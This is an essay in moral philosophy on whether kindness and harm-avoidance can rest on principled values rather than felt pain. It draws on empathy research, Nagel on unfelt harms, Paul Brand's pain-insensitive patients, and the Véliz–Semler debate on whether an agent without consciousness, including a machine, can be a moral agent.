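# Can kindness rest on values rather than felt pain?

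## The two questions and their terms

Moral philosophers disagree about how much kindness depends on feeling. Most people feel something when they help someone in pain. They wince, worry, or imagine the pain. Some philosophers think that moral conduct grows out of such feelings and would make no sense without them. Others think a person can help simply because she values other people's welfare and sees that someone is suffering, and that her help is no worse if she feels very little. The dispute goes back to eighteenth-century moral theory and continues in the psychology of empathy and in recent arguments about whether a machine could be a moral agent. There are two main questions. Can kindness and care come from values and reasons instead of feelings about others' pain, and still be fully moral? And must an agent be able to suffer to avoid harming others?

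The following case raises both questions. A man with a migraine lives between two neighbours who are drilling into their walls, and he asks each of them to stop. Ruth winces as if the pain were her own and stops drilling. Owen, who has never felt pain, stops too, because the noise is hurting the man. Both neighbours give the man the quiet he asked for. What, if anything, does Owen lack?

The answer depends on details that the story leaves out. Owen has never felt pain, but he may have felt lonely or ashamed, and he may worry about the man for the rest of the evening. Or he may never have felt anything at all. Everyday words like "feeling" and "empathy" don't clearly distinguish these two cases.

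### Pain, suffering and consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives the example of seeing a square, which is an experience but not normally a pleasant or unpleasant one. A creature whose experiences were all neutral in this way would be conscious but not sentient. Some writers use "consciousness" and "sentience" interchangeably, which causes confusion. Affect covers mental states that feel good or bad, including moods and emotions.

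Suffering is unpleasant experience that the subject minds. It overlaps with pain, but each can occur without the other. Patients on morphine sometimes report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and a widow's grief is suffering without bodily pain. So even if Owen has never felt bodily pain, he may still have suffered a good deal. If he is kind, that is some evidence about whether a moral agent must feel pain, but much weaker evidence about whether one must be able to suffer.

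### Responding to someone else's pain

Ruth's wince looks like affective empathy, which means feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. Cognitive empathy means correctly working out what another person feels or thinks, without having to feel it. A swindler can be very good at cognitive empathy. In a comment on the psychologist Batson's essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the primatologist Frans de Waal gave the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who understood what people wanted and used that understanding to exploit them. De Waal would not call that empathy at all, because the emotional connection was absent.

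Empathic concern is caring that another person fares well, whether or not one shares their feeling. A nurse may feel none of her patient's pain but still want him comfortable, and go back twice in the night to check on him. Batson gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom people feel concern even though he has no feeling to share. The two responses can also be opposites. In *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) describes watching a drug addict take another hit and become euphoric. Someone concerned for her would worry rather than share her joy.

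Personal distress is being upset by another's suffering in a way that looking away can relieve. A bystander at a road accident finds the cries unbearable and walks off until he can't hear them. This relieves him but doesn't help the victim. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, distinguish distress, which is self-oriented, from concern, which is other-oriented. We can't tell from the drilling case which of these Ruth has, because she is holding the drill, and stopping it is both the kind thing to do and the quickest way to end her own discomfort.

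Hume and other eighteenth-century writers used "sympathy" to mean sharing another's feeling, whereas the word now usually means concern. Batson defines empathic concern as an emotion that includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. If that is right, an Owen with no affect could not have it, however reliably he looked after his neighbours. Whether some other state of his would count as care is in dispute, so a definition shouldn't settle it in advance.

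### Acting for reasons

A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, such as the fact that it would hurt someone. In Semler's example, Aleks can walk home by a short path, injuring a bystander, or by a longer one that injures nobody. Aleks might notice that the bystander would be hurt but give that fact no weight. He recognises a moral reason only when he counts the injury against taking the short path.

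A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Toddlers act but are not yet moral agents because, as Semler puts it, they lack moral concepts. Philosophers have also used the term for beings that have duties, handle moral matters competently, or deserve praise and blame, and it isn't obvious that these always go together.

Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain the reason and apply it to new cases. For example, a tenant who knows only that the house rules forbid drilling after ten at night may obey them perfectly, but not know what to do when a neighbor with a migraine asks him to stop playing the piano at noon.

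Moral worth is the credit a right action earns because of why the agent did it. If Owen had stopped drilling because he feared a complaint to the landlord, his action would have been right but would have had little moral worth.

Principled value is the most important of these terms for Owen's case. It means a lasting commitment to treat something, such as another's welfare, as a reason for action. The agent keeps this commitment on reflection and applies it across cases. Unlike a passing impulse to be nice, a principled value would lead Owen to stop for a neighbour he dislikes too, and to think about the noise next week without waiting for a knock on the door.

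Batson suggests that people may have a motive he calls principlism, which aims at upholding a moral principle such as justice or fairness. He separates it from altruism, which aims at another person's welfare. A principled value can have either aim, so "principled" here does not have to mean "devoted to principles". Owen, for example, stops because the noise is hurting the man. He needn't be thinking about a rule of kindness, or about what sort of person he would be if he broke it.

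### What "grounded in felt pain" can mean

The claim that kindness is grounded in felt pain may be about how we learned to care. Sophie de Grouchy made such a claim in 1798, when she argued that privileged people who skip the "school of pain and adversity" end up short of compassion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) recounts. This is still an open question. Prinz denies that children need empathy to acquire a moral sense, because a child who hurts someone gets shouted at or sent to her room and comes to associate harm with fear, sadness and shame. *From ape empathy to human morality?* replies that empathy may yet prove necessary to the development of at least some forms of morality. But even if Prinz is right that children can learn morality without sharing a victim's pain, on his account they still learn it through suffering of their own.

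The claim may instead be about what motivates us now. On this reading, Ruth puts down the drill because she winced, and she would have carried on if she had neither winced nor expected to.

Or it may be about what justifies caring: pain is the reason why it is right to stop.

An argument for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Suppose a woman became a doctor because her brother died of meningitis. Thirty years later, she goes to work out of habit and conviction. She should treat a patient because he is ill, and he would have just as strong a claim on her if she had never had a brother. So her grief can explain why she became a doctor without being what motivates her now or what makes treating him right.

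Writers in the eighteenth century already distinguished some of these. Francis Hutcheson, one of the first to argue that we have a moral sense, separated "exciting" reasons, which move us to act, from "justifying" reasons. He held that the moral sense supplies only justifying reasons, and that benevolence moves us to act. Kant took nearly the opposite view of feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he thought that theories of a moral sense might explain why we approve of things, or what prompts us to act morally, but could not justify the approval.

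The claim about justification also leaves open whose pain is meant. Hardly anyone on either side would deny that the man's migraine is an excellent reason to stop drilling, but the migraine is his. Prinz makes this point about empathy, arguing that when an action is wrong because it hurts someone, the harm makes it wrong, not our vicarious experience of it. So a person can believe that suffering matters enormously, or even that nothing else matters, without concluding that whoever responds to it must be able to suffer. That conclusion needs a further argument, for instance that nobody can understand how bad pain is without having felt some.

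### What is missing, and what for

Anyone making such an argument has to specify what the agent lacks. Owen might lack only bodily pain. He might lack affective empathy, and so never share other people's feelings. He might lack all affect, and so never enjoy or mind anything. Or he might lack phenomenal consciousness, like the robot Semler asks readers to imagine building, which has every sophisticated capacity except experience.

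These four run roughly from the smallest loss to the largest, but a larger loss doesn't always include the smaller ones. An agent without consciousness has no affect, and without affect it can't share a feeling. Bodily pain and affective empathy, however, can each exist without the other. Someone who has never had a headache may still catch another person's fear, while having frequent headaches doesn't guarantee being moved by anyone else's.

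We also need to specify what the agent is supposed to be unable to do. The least demanding standard is harmless conduct, which a drill with a flat battery meets as well as Owen does. Acting for moral reasons is more demanding, because Owen has to stop because of the hurt to the man. This doesn't guarantee harmlessness, since even well-meant advice can do harm. The most demanding standard is full moral worth and virtue, which requires Owen's reasons, and perhaps his whole way of responding, to be faultless.

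Each argument in this debate links a point on the scale of losses to a point on the scale of moral standards. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, considers algorithms, which fall near the far end of the scale of losses. She argues that what does not feel cannot value anything, and that what does not value cannot act for moral reasons. Semler denies a closely related link, arguing that an entity with no consciousness could have the capacities that moral agency requires, but grants that no such entity exists yet and that the claim is to some extent speculative. *Empathy and Its Role in Morality* (2015) considers a smaller loss and a higher standard. It includes the claim that an agent sometimes needs empathy to be most praiseworthy for an action, which is compatible with Semler's view of moral agency.

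If an agent without any consciousness could act for moral reasons, then a lack of affect can't by itself rule out acting for them, because that agent lacks affect too. The inference doesn't work in reverse, from a lesser lack to a greater one. Kind people who have never felt bodily pain show that kindness doesn't require bodily pain, but they don't show that someone without any affect, like Owen, could be kind. Even a lifetime of harmless conduct doesn't establish that an agent has acted for a moral reason.

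Claims about emotion and decency also differ in which agents they cover. "Human beings need emotion to be decent" could be true because of how human brains and childhoods work, while a differently built agent might become decent without emotion. Semler allows that the claim about humans may be correct and denies only that it holds for every possible moral agent. Evidence about people bears directly on the human claim but much more weakly on the general one.

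### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral judgement or motivation depends on feeling. Its best-known source is David Hume (1711–1776), who based morality on human nature, mainly on our emotional responses to other people's behaviour, and argued that reason alone cannot move us to act. Some sentimentalists say that emotions explain our moral judgements, some that judgements partly consist of emotions, and others that moral facts depend on our responses or that we know those facts through emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject treats these claims as logically independent. None of them is about bodily pain, and a sentimentalist need not value empathy highly either. Prinz calls himself a good old-fashioned sentimentalist and holds that moral judgements involve emotions such as anger, guilt and admiration, but he thinks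 that empathy is by and large bad for morality. He could overlook the fact that Owen doesn't wince, but would be far more troubled if Owen had never felt guilt or anger.

Rationalism is the family of views on which moral judgement or motivation depends on reason, which can move us without a prior feeling. Its best-known source is Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who was drawn to sentimentalism early in his career and then turned against it. He came to think that moral requirements bind all rational beings unconditionally, whereas feelings vary from person to person. If duty rested on feeling, it would seem to bind the tender-hearted more strongly than everyone else. Kant located the foundation of morality in the rational will, which gives itself the moral law and can hold itself to it. His example of a philanthropist who helps others without any sympathy still dominates discussions of moral worth.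 But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison of the two philosophers also quotes him on an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, because it can move us to do what the thought of duty alone might not. For Kant, then, Ruth's wince would be useful, but Owen would have the same obligation without it.

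## Harm, and what pain contributes to avoiding it

On most philosophical accounts of harm, a good deal of it doesn't hurt anybody. Some does, like the drilling noise that Owen stopped because it was hurting the man next door. If all harm were like that, someone who had never felt pain might seem badly placed to avoid causing it.

Suppose the man with the migraine leaves a spare key with his friend Tom. While the man is away, Tom lets himself in and reads the man's diaries aloud to a party of mutual friends, who find them hilarious. Tom puts the diaries back, and nobody ever tells the man. Everyone stays polite to his face, and he enjoys Tom's company until he dies. Has Tom harmed him?

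### What harm is

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if he would have been better off had it not happened. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* names this as one of the two most prominent accounts. To apply it to Tom's case, we also need to know what makes a person better or worse off. If only experience counts, Tom did no harm, since the man's days felt exactly as they would have felt anyway. If satisfied desires count, Tom did harm him, because the man wanted his diaries to stay private and his friend to be loyal, and got neither. Other philosophers believe in objective goods, such as friendship and knowledge, which are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. They can also say that Tom harmed him, because the man lacked the real friendship he thought he had.

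The comparative account therefore has to be combined with a theory of well-being. Its supporters often count its neutrality between such theories as an advantage, but *Harm*, a paper on how the account handles well-being, argues that the account is not really neutral.

The comparative account also has trouble with substitutes. Suppose another guest would have read the diaries out if Tom hadn't. The man would then have been no better off without Tom's performance, so the account implies that Tom didn't harm him, which is hard to believe. The other prominent account, the causal one, avoids this result. It says that an event harms someone if it causes him to be in a bad state. If being a laughing stock is a bad state, Tom caused it, even if someone else would otherwise have done so. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, accepts two kinds of harm, the loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being.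 On that view, we would ask both whether the man lost something he had before the party and whether he ended up in a condition that is bad in itself.

### Harms nobody feels

In *Death*, the philosopher Nagel (1970) argues that a betrayal can be bad for someone who never learns of it. People who think Tom did no harm can appeal to the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel points out that if this were true, a man's friends could betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him, and none of it would be a misfortune for him so long as he never suffered as a result. Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is already bad. If the unhappiness were the only bad thing about it, it would be hard to see why the discovery should upset anyone.

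In another of Nagel's cases, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most of us would still pity him, although we don't pity a three-month-old baby in much the same state. Nagel argues that the misfortune belongs to the adult, whom we identify by his history and his possibilities as well as by how he feels now.

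If painless death is a harm of this kind, it is the gravest one. Nagel argues that death is bad only because of what it takes away, which is why Keats's death in his twenties seems more tragic than Tolstoy's at 82. The old objection is that a dead person isn't there to suffer the loss. *Death does not harm the one who dies* defends this objection and argues that the analogy with betrayal fails. The cases certainly differ, because the man with the diaries is still alive while his friends are laughing. But even someone who thinks that only experience matters can count a painless killing as a harm, because it deprives the victim of pleasures he would have had. She can still deny that Tom did any harm.

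She can also say that Tom wronged the man without harming him. I think that is a respectable position, but it makes little difference to how people should treat other people's diaries.

A woman who detected other people's pain perfectly but responded to nothing else would help a neighbour with a migraine. But she would see no objection to Tom's party, or to killing a hermit in his sleep. Predicting pain as well as detecting it wouldn't help her, because in these cases there is no pain to predict. To avoid such harms, she would have to care about what people want or what they stand to lose.

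### Victims who cannot suffer

All of this concerns the victim. Even if harm were nothing but suffering, only the victim would have to be able to suffer, not whatever caused the harm. A falling roof tile can injure a pedestrian without feeling anything.

Some philosophers doubt that even the victim of a harm must be able to suffer. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* discusses David Chalmers's thought experiment about "Vulcans", conscious beings who have no affect. A Vulcan never enjoys or minds anything, but may still want to advance science, build a family and help those around it. Chalmers thinks that killing one would be monstrous. If he is right, we can harm a being that cannot suffer.

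David DeGrazia takes the opposite view of a similar case, in which angels without feelings do what is right simply because it is right. He thinks that if the angels don't care emotionally whether their aims succeed, they seem to have no interests and nothing at stake, even though they may appear to have an interest in being left alone. Jonathan Birch disagrees, arguing that a rational being that endorses its goals on reflection has morally significant interests, whether or not failure would frustrate it.

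Shepherd finds both the case for the Vulcans and the case against them somewhat compelling. He also notices that anyone who sides with the Vulcans faces awkward pressure to admit that we could harm a philosopher's zombie, which functions like a human being but experiences nothing. Consciousness alone doesn't seem to make killing Vulcans wrong, since a creature whose only experience was of slight brightness would have nothing to lose. Perhaps killing them is wrong because they have goals, but zombies have goals too.

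A Vulcan could be an agent as well as a victim, and Chalmers describes Vulcans who value helping others. He can stipulate this in a thought experiment, but that doesn't show that a creature without feelings could value anything. DeGrazia wonders whether "values" is the right word for what his angels have, and Véliz's argument about algorithms rests on a similar doubt.

### Three ways of doing no harm

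The man's diaries might go unread for different reasons. A robot vacuum passes his shelf every morning and doesn't read them because it can't read. A human cleaner leaves them shut because her agency forbids staff to open clients' papers. A better friend than Tom leaves them shut because reading them would harm the man.

The vacuum cleaner, the cleaner and the friend might behave alike for years. Then a pipe bursts while the man is away, and someone has to open the diaries page by page to dry them. The vacuum cleaner keeps cleaning around the puddle. If the cleaner has only the rule to guide her, she leaves the diaries to rot. The friend opens them, tries not to read, and tells the man afterwards. She can depart from her usual behaviour because she knows what it was for. Many people who follow rules are like her, since they adopted the rules to protect someone. The test is whether that person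 still matters to them in a situation the rule doesn't cover.

The friend isn't always the safest of the three, because she may misjudge what the man would want. A cleaner who never opens anything can't make that mistake. But only the friend is clearly acting for a moral reason, and the interesting claim about suffering is about agents like her, since a vacuum cleaner can leave a diary alone without suffering.

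### Bodies without pain

The strongest evidence that pain matters concerns the harm people do to themselves. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin, in *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, review cases of people who have lacked normal pain from birth. Those with congenital insensitivity don't perceive pain, usually because of an inherited disorder of the nerves that carry it. Those with congenital indifference perceive it but show no aversion to it. Both groups suffer injuries they barely notice, including broken bones and burns, and some bite their own tongues and hands.

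The surgeon Paul Brand met several such patients. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes a girl called Tanya who, at about eighteen months, bit off the tip of her finger and painted with the blood. By eleven she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Another patient, Jane, was so careful that her doctor called her a prize patient. When her car slid into a ditch, she tried to lift a wheel, heard a crack and drove herself to hospital with a broken back. She died at twenty from a urinary infection she hadn't felt.

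These are hospital cases, and people who manage better may never see a surgeon. Some of the disorders also do other damage. One form disrupts the control of sweating and temperature and usually brings intellectual disability, so we can't blame every injury or early death on missing pain alone. Even so, the pattern of injuries is hard to explain if pain is useless. One of Brand's leprosy patients, Pedro, still had feeling in a nickel-sized spot on his left palm. He used it to test the heat of coffee cups and kept that hand undamaged for fifteen years.

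Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage, seems to show that noticing pain isn't enough to make someone avoid harm. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients who didn't pull away from painful stimuli or react normally to threatening gestures, and who seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. In the philosopher Nikola Grahek's influential interpretation, such patients have "pain without painfulness", meaning that they feel the pain but don't mind it. Some laugh when a doctor pricks them and offer another part of the body.

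In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) doubt that people with pain asymbolia feel pain. In Berthier's threshold test, three patients first called an electric shock painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, against 3.9 for five controls, and Berthier's team didn't consider the difference significant. That suggests fairly normal detection, but the groups were tiny. Many asymbolia patients also have trouble understanding language, which makes it risky to rely on their descriptions. One said that it hurt but that she didn't know what it was, and that maybe it was her heart. Griffith and Kind concede that a few patients have little or no such trouble.

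Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that people with pain asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. This would explain why five of Berthier's six patients also ignored spoken threats. A threat doesn't hurt, so the absence of hurt can't fully explain why they ignored it. If Klein is right, their indifference to pain is one result of no longer caring about their bodies.

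### Brand's substitute for pain

Brand spent much of his career with leprosy patients. The International Leprosy Association credits him with the idea that these patients lose fingers and toes because pain doesn't warn them of injury, not because the disease makes flesh decay. He therefore tried to build them a new warning system. Engineers at Louisiana State University made pressure and temperature sensors smaller than a shirt button, and Brand's team fitted them into gloves and socks. They hoped to keep the good parts of pain without the bad.

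At first the warnings were painless. A device like a hearing aid hummed under normal pressure, buzzed when the danger was slight and made a piercing sound when it was real. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm, decide it was false and carry on. Blinking lights were no more effective.

The team then made the warning painful. Since leprosy usually spares the warm parts of the body, they taped an electric coil into the armpit, where patients could still feel a shock. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules, and didn't connect them with danger to their hands. Brand watched one of his most conscientious volunteers, Charles, trying to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle. When the shock made him jerk backwards, Charles thought for a moment, disconnected the wire under his arm, forced the bolt loose and reconnected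 the wire.

After five years and more than a million dollars, Brand gave up. He concluded that a warning must be unpleasant and that the person must be unable to switch it off. In a 1978 interview, reproduced in *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (Yancey, 2003), he also said that a useful system would have no cut-off switch or would keep it out of the patient's reach.

### From protecting oneself to protecting others

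It is tempting to draw a larger lesson from Charles. If people who know they are damaging their own hands carry on regardless, why expect an agent that can't hurt to take any more trouble over somebody else's? Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A warning that doesn't hurt fails to protect the person who receives it.
2. It fails because it doesn't hurt.
3. Warnings about harm to other people work in the same way.
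4. So an agent that cannot hurt will fail to protect other people.

Brand's book contains a counterexample to the claim that painless warnings fail. People with diabetes often lose feeling in their feet, walk on open sores and end up with amputations. John Davidson, who ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta, began to require every patient to take off shoes and socks at each visit so that a podiatrist could check their feet. Brand and Yancey report that this halved the clinic's amputation rate, although the sores hurt no more than before. Painless warnings can work if somebody checks regularly and acts on what they find. They do badly when the danger is sudden, as when someone is about to lean on a hot engine, or when the patient is alone and wants to finish a job.

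Where painless warnings did fail, the lack of pain may not have been to blame. The sensors corroded and gave false alarms, so ignoring them was sometimes sensible. More importantly, the shocks did hurt, and Charles got round them anyway. A painful warning gives people a reason to stop the pain, which they may do without removing the danger. Brand also saw this in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who begged him to relieve their pain. Some took so many steroids that their bones decalcified.

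Brand thought that the shocks had no natural connection with the patients' sense of self. This fits Klein's account of asymbolia better than it fits the idea that hurting is essential. Perhaps caring about our bodies protects us, and pain is how most of us find out that they are being damaged. Tanya's history makes it plausible that children learn to care about their bodies by getting hurt. But that would explain how human beings come to care, and it wouldn't show that an adult needs the pain every time.

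The argument is weakest where it moves from protecting oneself to protecting others. Ruth can't feel her neighbour's migraine. She learns about it when he tells her, just as Owen does. We all rely on signals other than the injury's own pain to detect harm to other people's bodies, as Brand's patients did with their own, and we still protect each other fairly often. Wincing at other people's injuries may prompt us to protect them, as pain prompts us to protect ourselves, but Brand's experiments can't show this because he never tested how his volunteers treated anyone else. Nicolas Danziger's study of how people born without pain respond to other people's injuries, which the British Psychological Society reported, is more relevant.

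If the wince works like Brand's shock, it has the same defect, because a person can stop it without addressing the harm. A bystander does this when he walks away from a road accident until he can't hear the cries, as Charles did with the wire.

Protecting other people also makes different demands from protecting our own bodies. To look after a foot, we have to adjust our weight thousands of times a day, and no one could do that by thinking about each adjustment. Much of the harm we might do to others, like reading their diaries, comes from choices we have time to think about. When we cause harm without thinking, as when an adult grips a child's hand too tightly, the child's pain usually makes her complain, and the adult only has to take notice.

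One of Brand's stories even suggests the opposite. In a village in New Guinea, he saw a woman drop a yam into a charcoal fire. She glanced at an old man nearby, who shuffled over, reached into the coals with a hand that had no fingers left, gave her the yam and sat down again. He helped her readily but took no care of himself. We don't know why he did it. It may have been habit, and one incident doesn't prove much about kindness. Still, an argument that treats protecting oneself and protecting others as the same thing would lead us to expect less help from him.

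The phrase "cannot hurt" is also too loose in this argument. Brand's patients lacked bodily pain, some of them only in their hands and feet. They could still feel bored or proud, and they strongly resented the shocks. We can therefore learn very little from them about whether an agent with no affect would be callous or kind.

A worry about control does carry over. Charles knew what the shock meant, but he wanted the bolt loose more than he wanted to spare his hand. Owen may likewise know what his drill is doing to the man next door but decide it doesn't matter on a day when he badly wants his shelves up. By definition, someone with a principled value doesn't drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Whether an agent without feelings could have such a value, and be moved by it, depends on what motivation requires. Brand's project couldn't have tested that, because all his volunteers had feelings.

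## Understanding harm without having felt it

In the drilling case, Owen stops because the noise is hurting the man next door. That assumes he knows what it is for something to hurt. He knows the word, and he has seen people take tablets and lie down in dark rooms. But suppose he has never felt anything unpleasant, in body or mind. Then he may understand "your drill is hurting me" only as well as a man deaf from birth understands "you're singing flat". The deaf man can look the phrase up, check his pitch with a tuner and stop singing, but he may still have no idea what everyone was wincing at.

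### Véliz's argument

Véliz discusses a case much like Owen's. A woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it is painful. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. For Véliz, a reason is something that matters to us because we understand its moral significance, and the zombie doesn't know what is bad about a crushed toe.

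Her argument can be set out like this:

1. A moral agent must be capable of being morally responsible for what it does.
2. Moral responsibility requires moral understanding, including an understanding of what it means to inflict pain on someone.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing from experience what pain is like.
4. A being that has never felt anything has no such experience.
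5. So a being that has never felt anything is not a moral agent.

Véliz thinks that a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough for competent moral agency, and that the gap between two people shrinks as their experiences become more alike. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain.

Véliz mentions the unpleasantness of enmity alongside the sharpness of a knife blade, which suggests that Owen would pass if he had been lonely but had never felt bodily pain. If so, her argument is about suffering in general, and bodily pain is just the most convenient example.

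She gives two reasons for thinking experience matters so much. One is that we use it to imagine the effects of our actions. She compares sentience to an internal laboratory, where we try out an action and get some sense of the pain or pleasure it would cause. Someone who had never felt either would have no such experience to draw on.

Her other reason is that rules are a poor replacement for this sense. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people frown or cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would still be avoiding tears rather than suffering, and it would eventually withhold bad news from someone who needed to hear it. Véliz thinks such a machine will often go wrong in situations that nobody foresaw. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, so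 evidence about behaviour could count for or against it.

Even if the argument is sound about pain, it may not extend to painless harms like the one Tom caused. An agent without feelings might understand what Tom did wrong, since the man wanted his diaries kept private. Véliz could reply that the agent wouldn't really understand wanting either, because she thinks we need a feel for pleasure, meaningfulness and satisfaction to have any conception of the good. But that claim is much broader than the one about pain, and examples like the crushed toe support it less.

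### Mary and the first migraine

A thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson supports the claim that understanding pain takes experience. As *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* recounts, Jackson's 1982 version describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white monitor. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson asks whether she learns anything more when she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time.

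Jackson thought it obvious that she does. He concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, must be false, since Mary already had all the physical information. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. Some say Mary only gains an ability, such as imagining red, and others say that knowing what an experience is like may itself be a kind of physical knowledge. Véliz needs only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* calls the knowledge intuition, not the conclusion about physicalism. The intuition is that no amount of physical information about an experience is enough for knowing what it is like.

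Suppose that Owen has read everything there is to read about migraine, including the memoirs, and then gets his first one. It would be odd if it felt much as he had expected. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone in this position would gain new normative knowledge, which is knowledge about what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. Kahane is arguing against a family of theories about practical reasons, but the argument is also useful to Véliz. Jackson's Mary learns what red looks like, which has no obvious moral importance. If Owen learns something about why pain is bad, he was missing knowledge that a moral agent might need.

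Imagine a country where people will pay a month's wages to avoid sitting in an odd-numbered seat. A visitor could learn this and never put anyone in one, and knowing that people hated those seats would be a good reason not to. But he would still wonder what was wrong with them, and if even-numbered seats became expensive, he might decide that people should get used to the odd ones. Before his first migraine, Owen may think about pain in much the same way.

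I think this is the best case for saying that Owen's understanding is incomplete, but it's harder to show that it is too incomplete for him to be a moral agent. The visitor understands why he shouldn't seat people where they will be miserable. People who have had plenty of headaches often tell migraine sufferers to get over it, so experience doesn't always prevent that mistake.

### Whether "wrong" is like "red"

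The philosopher Rodogno argues, as Semler reports it, that we can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if we have mastered when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares this to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she can't grasp why some colours make people feel calm or tired, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means.

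Semler thinks this asks too much. The blind woman may be unable to make some inferences, but it would be strange to say that she has no concept of red. The same goes for Mary, and Semler notes that philosophers on both sides of that debate assume she has the concept before she leaves her room. The blind woman can also learn that blue calms people and what brain mechanisms explain this. She might even guess that red suggests anger, because of its links with fire and blood.

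Rodogno also thinks we need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness as we grow up. Semler agrees that emotions matter in human moral learning, but thinks another kind of agent might learn the concept from examples or explicit definitions. She says that whether anyone could build such an agent may be an open empirical question, and that we shouldn't assume the answer is no.

Rodogno's requirement differs from Véliz's. A woman who had often been in pain but had never felt guilt or indignation would have the experience that Véliz's argument about pain requires, but she would fail Rodogno's test. Someone born without bodily pain would pass that test if he felt guilty whenever he hurt people.

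### Semler's reply

Semler's own argument starts from the concept of pain. We use a first-person concept of pain when something hurts us and a third-person concept when we think about other people's pain. Even Ruth has to use the third-person concept when she thinks about her neighbour's migraine. Semler imagines an agent that has everything in the concept of pain except the knowledge of what pain feels like. The agent knows that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations and how to fulfil them. She adds that nobody fully possesses any concept, and that a person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any.

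Véliz would disagree with Semler that the agent in that description knows pain is bad in the way a moral agent has to know it. A machine could store the sentence "causing pain is bad", but she thinks that for something that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a weight attached to each.

Semler therefore describes what the agent must be able to do with its concepts. It has to notice morally relevant facts, whether by seeing someone in pain, by inference, or by being told. It has to count those facts as reasons and be able to change its decision when the reasons change, like someone who is dividing money between two people and learns that one of them has stolen from the other. Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness.

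In the case of the crushed toe, suppose the zombie moves its foot when the woman says that it hurts, but would have stayed put if she had been an actress rehearsing the line. Then it is keeping track of whether she is in pain, not just obeying her words, and it would be strange to say that her pain played no part in why it moved.

A person could do some of this by following a moral rulebook, as Semler acknowledges, without understanding why the rules matter. For an account of understanding she turns to the philosopher Hills, who lists six abilities. Put in terms of wrongness, someone who understands why an action is wrong can:

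- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that the action is wrong when she learns the reason;
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case;
- give the right explanation when she learns that the action is wrong;
- give the right explanation in the similar case too.

Owen might well have all six. If he hears that a nurse upstairs works nights, he can conclude that he shouldn't drill at eleven in the morning either. If someone tells him it would be wrong to slam the front door at that hour, he can explain why. These are abilities to reason and apply moral concepts to new situations, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires consciousness.

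Véliz might accept the list and still doubt that an agent without feelings could keep this up as the cases got stranger. The crying child at the vaccination clinic is a case where an agent has to apply its understanding afresh. Semler answers other critics' similar worry that nobody can reduce morality to a code. She says any such difficulty comes from how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. An agent without consciousness needn't follow a rulebook, and could deliberate much as we do. That is a fair reply to the claim that such an agent must rely on rules, but it leaves open what the agent would use in cases the rules don't cover.

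Some philosophers don't think moral understanding depends on the ability to give explanations. Sliwa, whom Semler discusses, objects that accounts based on explanation confuse having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. Most of us, for example, have known that a joke was cruel without being able to say why. Sliwa thinks moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and that our emotional responses give us a more complete conception of what makes an action wrong.

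This seems to support Véliz, but Sliwa also holds that feeling is only one of several ways to achieve moral understanding. Semler infers that an agent without feelings could use the others. She grants that it might never fully grasp what makes some actions wrong, or that its grasp might lack richness, but thinks it could still understand enough to be a moral agent. I'm not sure Sliwa's view supports that conclusion. People can learn a language from books, from friends or by living abroad, and none of these is essential, but someone who had only books might never learn to follow a joke.

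### Refugees and octopuses

Semler uses examples to argue that our own experience contributes less to moral understanding than we think. In one, Mel has often been sad, but this doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for suggesting that it did. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand that being one is morally significant. Semler adds that if we said a man couldn't understand the moral significance of what women experience at work, we would excuse him too easily for ignoring it.

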